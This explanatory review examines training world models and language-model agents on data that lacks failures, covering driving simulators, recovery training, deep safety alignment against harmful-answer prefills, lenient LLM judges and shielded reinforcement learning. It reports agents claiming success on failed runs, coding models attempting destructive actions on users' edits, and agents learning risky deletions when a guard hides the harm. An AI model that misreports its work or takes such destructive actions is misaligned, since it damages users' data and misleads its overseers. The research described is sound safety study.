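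### Bad driving from a simulator

Accident videos rarely come with measurements of the car's path, so researchers usually have to estimate it from the footage. A simulator records the path exactly and puts nobody at risk. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) used the CARLA simulator to produce the unsafe driving that real datasets lack. A competent program drove for one second, then a reckless one took over for four seconds and turned off course, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and accelerated into the vehicle ahead.

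About half of the 88,000 simulated clips contained such driving. The rest of the training data was 4 million clips from online driving videos and 85,000 from NAVSIM.

During training, the model received half of the NAVSIM clips without the car's planned path, so that it also learned what drivers normally do next. It always received the path with the simulated clips. A street scene doesn't show why a car suddenly swerves off the road, so a model trained on such clips without the path might learn to predict swerving for ordinary drivers.

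Yang and colleagues also trained a reward model to score the generated videos. It learned from 35,000 simulated clips to predict CARLA's infraction score, which penalises collisions, traffic-light violations, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly. The simulator supplies this score automatically, so nobody has to watch and judge hypothetical accidents, as people did for ReQueST. The researchers then used the reward model on ReSim's videos of real streets. In 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes, where one of two driving policies succeeded and the other failed, choosing between their paths gave these scores out of 100:

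| Way of choosing | Score |
|---|---|
| Always one policy | 47.7 or 47.2 |
| Vista's reward | 59.2 |
| Averaging the two policies | 66.8 |
| ReSim trained without simulated clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better path | 94.2 |

Adding simulated clips to the world model's training improved the choice by 4.4 points. ReSim without those clips was already 10.5 points ahead of Vista, so much of the full version's lead must have other causes. Simple averaging, which needs no world model, came within 3 points of the version without the clips. The reward model learned entirely from simulation, and the table has no row that isolates its contribution.

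Training on simulated driving also helped ReSim's videos follow the requested path. On real scenes from a dataset that ReSim had not trained on, the measured deviation from a human driver's path was 1.18 without simulated clips and 0.86 with them, compared with 1.89 for Vista. Real video scored 0.58 rather than zero because the method of measuring paths from video has errors.

Better path-following addresses the most common error in the accident scenes, in which the camera car stopped or slowed without a command to do so. These tests do not show how often ReSim would predict a real crash half a second away. The simulated data also included reckless driving only by the camera car. That is useful training for predicting the results of the camera car's own bad manoeuvres, but probably less useful for predicting what happens when another driver runs a red light.

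### Searching for a crash

A model may be capable of generating a crash and still do so rarely. If one video in a hundred shows the crash, a batch of ten will miss it about 90% of the time, and each video can take minutes to produce. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for the bad outcome instead of waiting for it to turn up:

1. The world model generates a video from random starting noise.
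2. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, estimates the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether a collision occurs.
3. The program adjusts the noise to raise log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no").
4. It repeats the process, 20 times for driving videos.

A penalty keeps the adjusted noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Without it, the search can produce distorted videos that score highly but show impossible events. Seo and colleagues tested this on a toy car whose steering sometimes reversed at random, so they knew exactly which routes could end in failure. The full method reliably found possible failures and seldom flagged a safe route, but it raised many false alarms when the penalty was removed.

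The search could not make the original Vista model produce collisions. In one scene near an impact, the other car disappeared from the video. After further training on data that included dashcam collisions, Vista showed the crash. The retrained version's unsteered videos matched the description of a collision better than the original's steered ones. Because the two versions share a design, comparing them gives better evidence that the training data caused the problem than comparing Vista with the neutral world model.

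Steering can therefore uncover bad outcomes that a model rarely predicts, but not ones that are absent from its predictions. In a second set of experiments, Seo and colleagues trained a world model of a robot arm on both successful and failed attempts. Steering raised the share of real failures that the model predicted from 54% to 94%.

The method was then applied to 40 successful demonstrations of each task. If steering could turn a demonstration into a failure, such as coffee beans spilling from an open bag, that demonstration counted a tenth as much as the others in training the robot's policy. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%. Reducing the weight of these demonstrations partly corrects for having only successes in the data, because some successes owe more to luck than to a safe method.

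### Realism, selection and false alarms

Real accident video shows how crashes look and unfold, and it includes other people's mistakes. But the clips are chosen because they ended in a crash. In Virginia Tech's study of ordinary drivers, only about one in ten serious conflicts ended in contact and the rest were near-crashes, whereas every conflict in a set of crash clips ends in contact. The neutral model's other clips came mostly from routine driving, so it probably saw few serious conflicts that somebody resolved, and it could learn that such conflicts always end in a crash.

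The right collision rate depends on the planned path. One in ten is too low for a path that drives on, since many of the near-crashes ended safely only because somebody braked or swerved, and a rate near 100% is too high for a path that brakes in time. To learn the difference, a model needs both crashes and near-crashes, each with the path the car took. The false-collision test on MM-AU used the earliest, calmest part of each video, so it is weak evidence about near-crashes. The field test is better evidence, because the neutral model favored braking once the dummy was crossing, although the van was moving slowly.

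A simulator can produce both a collision and a safe outcome from the same starting point, but its streets look artificial and programs control the other road users. Yang and colleagues mixed simulated clips with real ones to train ReSim, which reduced the visual problem but didn't remove it. ReSim still sometimes generates a car passing through a parapet.

The neutral world model offers a compromise, because it can place a specified danger in a real scene, although someone still has to think of the danger. In 158 nuScenes scenes, it was given dangerous paths for other road users, along with paths that avoided the conflict. Across these tests, the generated vehicles moved sideways about 96% as far as instructed, and the pedestrians about 84%.

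Steering raises a different problem because it searches for the worst outcome without estimating how likely it is. A planner that rejected every path with a possible crash might never pull out of a junction.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a journey. Suppose one moment in a thousand would lead to a crash if the car carried on, and a model detects 86% of these moments. In 100,000 moments, it would give 86 correct warnings, along with about 1,000 false ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or about 8,000 at 8%. Some of the false alarms would be harmless, because a false collision predicted for every candidate path does not favour one path over another. But if the model predicts the collision only for driving on, the car will brake for no reason, perhaps with another vehicle close behind.

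### A rule that learns nothing from the record

The simplest way to predict a collision is to assume that every other vehicle keeps its present speed and direction. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) compared this constant-velocity rule with a learned world model. Every half-second, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, picked an action: keep going, speed up, slow down, or change lane left or right. In one version, Jev received a text description of the scene, and in the others, a prediction of what each action would lead to over the next two seconds, such as a collision or a dangerously small gap.

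The learned world model is a small language model, not a video generator. It reads recent positions and speeds as text and predicts how up to nine vehicles will accelerate and steer. Half of its training episodes included stretches of forced actions, so it had seen mistakes and recoveries. The researchers tested each version in 500 simulated merging drives and in 500 drives among traffic replayed from recordings of two Californian freeways.

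| Prediction given to Jev | Collisions, simulated merging | Collisions, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Constant velocity | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Learned world model | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Copy of the simulator | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Almost all of the improvement came from having any prediction at all. The differences between the constant-velocity rule and the learned model are small enough to be due to chance. In the replayed traffic, there were 10 drives in which only the learned model crashed and 5 in which only the constant-velocity rule did.

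The rule does well partly because it does not learn from drives that ended safely. It assumes that other drivers will not brake or swerve, so its estimate for the next two seconds is close to the underlying risk. That assumption makes it too cautious when other drivers would react. In the replayed traffic, it gave false alarms for 17.0% of safe actions, compared with 10.0% for the learned model. It often treated slowing down as dangerous because it assumed that the car behind would not slow down too. After a passenger asked to stop, the car took 3.4 seconds to do so with the rule and 1.8 seconds with the learned model.

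The rule also works poorly on curves. On a simulated roundabout, it missed 29% of dangerous actions, while the learned model missed 7.5%, although neither version crashed in the driving tests there. The rule also handles a pedestrian standing at the kerb poorly, because her speed is zero and it predicts that she will stay there.

Qu and colleagues gave both methods exact positions and speeds, which a car with a camera has to estimate, so their result does not show that the rule would beat a video model on the road. But half a second before an impact, the vehicles' movements are largely determined, and a rule with reasonable distance estimates would probably predict many of the crashes missing from Vista's and GEM's videos. Developers could run such a rule alongside a video model and examine any scene where the rule predicts contact and the video shows none.

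## Language-model agents trained on flawless examples

A language-model agent works on a computer by reading a web page or the output of a command, then writing its next click, command or search as text. Developers often train such agents on records of successful work, a method called *supervised fine-tuning*. This is behaviour cloning applied to text, and it leaves the same gaps.

### Fine-tuning as imitation

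The state is everything the model has to go on: the instruction, its earlier actions and what the computer returned. The action is the next piece of text. Training minimises

loss = −(sum of log *π*(*a* | *s*) over all recorded steps)

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to the expert's action *a* in state *s*. A probability of 90% adds 0.1 to the loss and a probability of 10% adds 2.3. Nothing in the sum refers to a state the expert never reached.

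Suppose every demonstration of booking a flight goes from the search form to a list of fares and then to payment. If the agent picks a return date before the departure date, the site shows an error message and an empty form, a page that appears in none of the demonstrations. The agent may carry on as though the fares had appeared, and its errors then compound, as they do for a driving model trained by imitation.

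A language model has an advantage over the robot on the headland because, before fine-tuning, it learned from text that includes error messages and people dealing with them. But flawless demonstrations give it no practice in using that knowledge.

Flawless demonstrations are common in training sets for language-model agents. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier training sets for agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers. Four contain only perfect runs, about 84,000 in total. The other three include errors, but only one includes corrections, and each correction comes immediately after an artificial mistake.

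### Trying what the expert did not do

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, let the agent find out what other actions lead to. At each state in the expert's record, the model proposes several alternatives and the computer carries them out. Nobody scores the results. The model learns from them in one of two ways:

- *Implicit world modelling* trains the model to predict what the computer will return after each action, such as the error message after an invalid date. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's actions follows.
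- *Self-reflection* asks the model to compare the results and explain why the expert's action was better. For a shopper with a $20 limit, it might explain that a $30 shirt breaks the budget and a $15 one doesn't. The model then trains to write the explanation followed by the expert's action.

The researchers tested three models in eight environments, including household tasks, science experiments, travel planning, online shopping and software tool use. Both methods beat imitation in all 24 combinations, by 0.6 to 18.4 percentage points. The table gives success rates for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, in a simulated shop (WebShop) and on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld).

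| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitation, with longer reasoning when tested | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| Imitation, with explanations written without trying alternatives | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preferring the expert's action to the alternatives | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Implicit world modelling | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Self-reflection | 58.2% | 85.2% |

The method in the fourth row uses the same alternative actions but not their results, and it achieves only about half of the gain. Even that overstates its performance, because training soon collapsed and the researchers reported its best point. Seeing the consequences therefore seems to matter. The advantage over imitation also persisted after a later round of reinforcement learning in the three environments where the researchers tested this.

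The alternative actions all start from states the expert visited. In the flight example, the agent would learn that the wrong date leads to an error page, but neither method trains it to choose an action on that page. The agent also has to carry out the wrong actions, which is harmless in a simulated shop but could mean buying a ticket on a live airline site.

### Mistakes that surface later

Looking one step ahead helps only if the next page shows that something went wrong. Hu and colleagues ran six agents on long desktop tasks and traced each of 619 failures to the mistake that caused it. Typical mistakes included choosing records from the wrong year and misreading a quantity before placing an order. The mistakes became evident a median of 17 steps after the agents made them.

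They then had each agent resume its own failed runs from points up to 25 steps after the mistake, without telling it that anything was wrong. Kimi-K3, which could complete 66.9% of ordinary tasks from a clean start, noticed at most 18.5% of its own errors. No agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks from any of the resumption points, even with three tries. These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of recovery itself, because the resumed tasks were longer than the ordinary ones and the agent had already failed them once. Noticing the error helped surprisingly little, as agents finished the task in 15.6% of the runs in which they noticed it and 12.2% of those in which they didn't.

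To make training data, the researchers gave a smaller model hints about the earlier mistake and kept only the continuations that completed the task. They used a stronger model where the smaller one failed. They removed the hints before training so that the smaller model would learn to find errors without them. For comparison, they trained another copy of the smaller model on the same amount of text from flawless runs of the same tasks.

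| Fine-tuning data | Own errors noticed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Flawless runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

This is good evidence that the missing states matter, since more flawless data from the same tasks helped much less. But full recovery remained rare, rising from 1.2% to 4.7% when the model resumed right after the mistake and staying at zero when it resumed 20 or more steps later.

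*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares the shortest and longest successful runs by one model on about 1,100 hard command-line tasks. The longest runs contained more errors and recoveries, but agents trained on them did worse than agents trained on the shortest. The contrast with Hu and colleagues' result may come from how the models were trained. Hu and colleagues used errors from agents' own failures and trained the model to produce only the repair. A long run by another model contains that model's mistakes, and ordinary fine-tuning would teach the learner to copy those too.

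*Terminal-World* (2026) reports that penalising every step of a failed run made agents worse than leaving the run out, probably because many of the steps were correct. Four judge models each marked between 63% and 70% of a sample of "failed" runs as having completed the task. Such judges tend to overcount successes, so the true share may be lower. Even a run that did fail usually contains some correct steps.

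### Practice on the model's own errors

Even with reinforcement learning, a model may not learn to recover from its mistakes. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, where a program can calculate the shortest solution from any state. In 59% of failed runs, the agent took an action that made the shortest solution longer or the task impossible.

Most of these mistakes were reversible. When the researchers replayed 72 such failures by one model, it succeeded 8% of the time without help. Correcting the first mistake raised this to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the right action for the next two turns raised it to 58%. In these tasks, an agent that knew how to recover would do nearly as well as one that avoided the mistake.

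The trouble is that the model almost never tries the right action. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. An action with a 1% probability per attempt appears in only 8% of groups of eight.

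He and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which a better-informed copy of the model grades each word of the model's own attempts. This reduced failures that involved none of these mistakes by 21 percentage points, but failures that involved one by only 2. The model learned to avoid the mistaken action, whose typical probability fell from 99.9% to almost zero, but it didn't learn the right action, whose probability stayed below 1%.

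One remedy uses a larger model to read the finished runs, mark likely mistakes and suggest a good action for each of the few turns that follow. The student receives that action as a hint, writes a response in its own words, and then trains to produce the response without the hint. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way recovered from its mistakes more than three times as often as one trained with standard distillation.

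*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of the computer after a failed attempt and starts 16 new attempts from it. Each round of training mixes these recovery attempts with fresh tasks. Together with earlier fine-tuning on recoveries written by a stronger model, this raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, from 20.2% to 34.8%. Some of that gain must come from ordinary practice and from imitating the stronger model. A narrower comparison also supports recovery practice, because the model recovered more often than one trained with standard GRPO in all five categories of error the researchers examined.

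This kind of practice needs a simulated copy of the real environment, where mistakes have no real consequences. A developer can restore a virtual computer as often as necessary, but an email that has reached a customer is harder to take back.

### Stopping after a bad start

A model can learn from its own errors only if it makes them during training. Safety training shows what can happen when it doesn't. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. In the fine-tuning examples, the refusal begins with the first words of the answer, because people don't naturally write an answer that starts to help and then stops.

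Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers did not supply the missing training on how to continue after a harmful opening. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, training seldom penalises what follows a harmful opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests.

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

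P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

If a model has a 0.1% chance of opening an answer badly and a 90% chance of continuing badly once it has, the chance of both is 0.09% and the model looks very safe. But when an answer does open badly, the relevant figure is 90%. Training can make the combined chance tiny without changing that second figure.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 *recovery examples*, each containing a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The harmful beginning was left out in half of the training draws and was 1 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) long in the rest. The loss included only the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part. To keep the model helpful, the researchers also included ordinary requests paired with its original answers.

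To measure the effect, they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and checked how often the model went on to give harmful content.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The extra training also made the model more resistant to other attacks, though some still succeeded. On a test of general helpfulness, the share of its answers that beat a reference model's fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. All the openings in the table are within the 100 tokens used in training, so we can't tell from these results whether the model would stop later in a long answer.

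So few examples may have been enough because the model already had most of the necessary knowledge. A version of Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with an apology and the words "but I cannot". *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal states distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones even deep into the text, most clearly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Unlike the hikers' tracks, which contained no information about the fall, these models seem to contain information about the danger even as they continue a harmful answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes safety training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

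### Judges that accept failures

Reinforcement learning also needs something to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and developers increasingly use another model for this. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 runs that people had labelled. The best was right 89.7% of the time. Across all 27, judges wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. On 284 hard cases, the best judge scored 69.7%, no better than calling every run a failure.

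Sun and colleagues found that the judges erred because they relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges received changed only 5% to 7%. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore likely to pass. This differs from the problem with robot reward models trained only on successes, where the training data contains too few failures.

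The evidence that success-heavy data affects models is stronger in mathematical reasoning. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, examined models that score each step of a solution. In a widely used training set, 73.1% of the steps are correct although only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many right steps. One model accepted 95% of correct steps, but also 69% of wrong ones.

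Wrongly accepting bad answers limits what any amount of searching can achieve. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts all of them along with a share *α* of the wrong ones. If the system generates many answers and picks one that the judge accepts, its chance of being right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·*α*)

With *p* at 30% and *α* at 69%, this is 38%, no matter how many answers the system generates. A judge that rejects some right answers but accepts no wrong ones only makes the search longer.

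Agrawal and colleagues trained their model on pairs of right and wrong steps from the same point in a solution, which reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69% to 47%. That would raise the 38% to 48%. However, unbalanced data can't fully explain such errors, because another existing model they list erred in the opposite direction, rejecting 74% of wrong steps but accepting only 52% of right ones.

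*SWE-Critix* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model judged almost every failed coding-agent run a success. After it was trained for the task, it caught 64% of the failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a reward that discourages leniency in a judge that marks each step of a failed run. If 2 of 40 steps are wrong, a judge that approves all 40 is 95% accurate. The reward instead multiplies the share of right steps approved by the share of wrong steps caught, so this judge scores zero for its marking.

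World models can have a similar blind spot. *MLE-World* (2026) presents a world model that predicts a machine-learning program's output so that an agent needn't run the program. The researchers kept failed runs in the training data because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that world models' predictions are still unreliable for safety risks, especially further ahead.

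### When something blocks the dangerous action

Practice on its own errors can expose a model to situations missing from its training examples, but it does not reveal a risk if a safeguard prevents the harm during practice. Suppose a coding agent can tidy a folder with one sweeping deletion or by checking each file. Checking earns 8 points. The sweeping deletion earns 10 points if it does no harm, but has a 20% chance of destroying important data, which loses 100 points. Its true value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points.

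In training, a guard blocks any deletion that would lose data and has the files checked instead. With the guard in place, the sweeping deletion earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 on average, more than the 8 earned by checking. The agent learns to prefer the sweeping deletion, and will do serious damage if it later works without the guard.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) acknowledges this effect in its design, which uses a "shield" to replace unsafe actions with safe ones. If the agent credits its own choice with the reward that the replacement earned, it "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". That is acceptable as long as the shield stays in place. Another option is to penalise the agent whenever the shield replaces its action. In the folder example, any penalty above 8 points would make checking the better choice.

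A penalty may not be enough in practice. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a test in a snake game, in which researchers regularly removed the shield and ran 1,000 games. Agents trained without a shield avoided collisions better than agents trained with one, even when the shielded agents had lost 100 points for each blocked move. The researchers suspect the penalty was hard to learn from because it applied to moves that might lead to a collision later, not to the collision itself.

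*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found that agents become too dependent on a shield for it to be removed suddenly. It proposes applying the shield less and less often, so that the agent gradually experiences the consequences of its choices. This suits hazards that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

These results still apply to language-model agents only by analogy. The recovery experiments measured whether agents could complete failed tasks, not what they do once somebody removes a safeguard. A language model may also know from its earlier training that a sweeping deletion is dangerous, whereas the snake could learn about danger only by playing.

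Developers can sometimes train a model on simulated hazards, where its mistakes do no harm. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes an example involving a coding agent designed for long tasks. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not undoing them. No guard has to step in during such training, but developers can simulate only the hazards they already know about.
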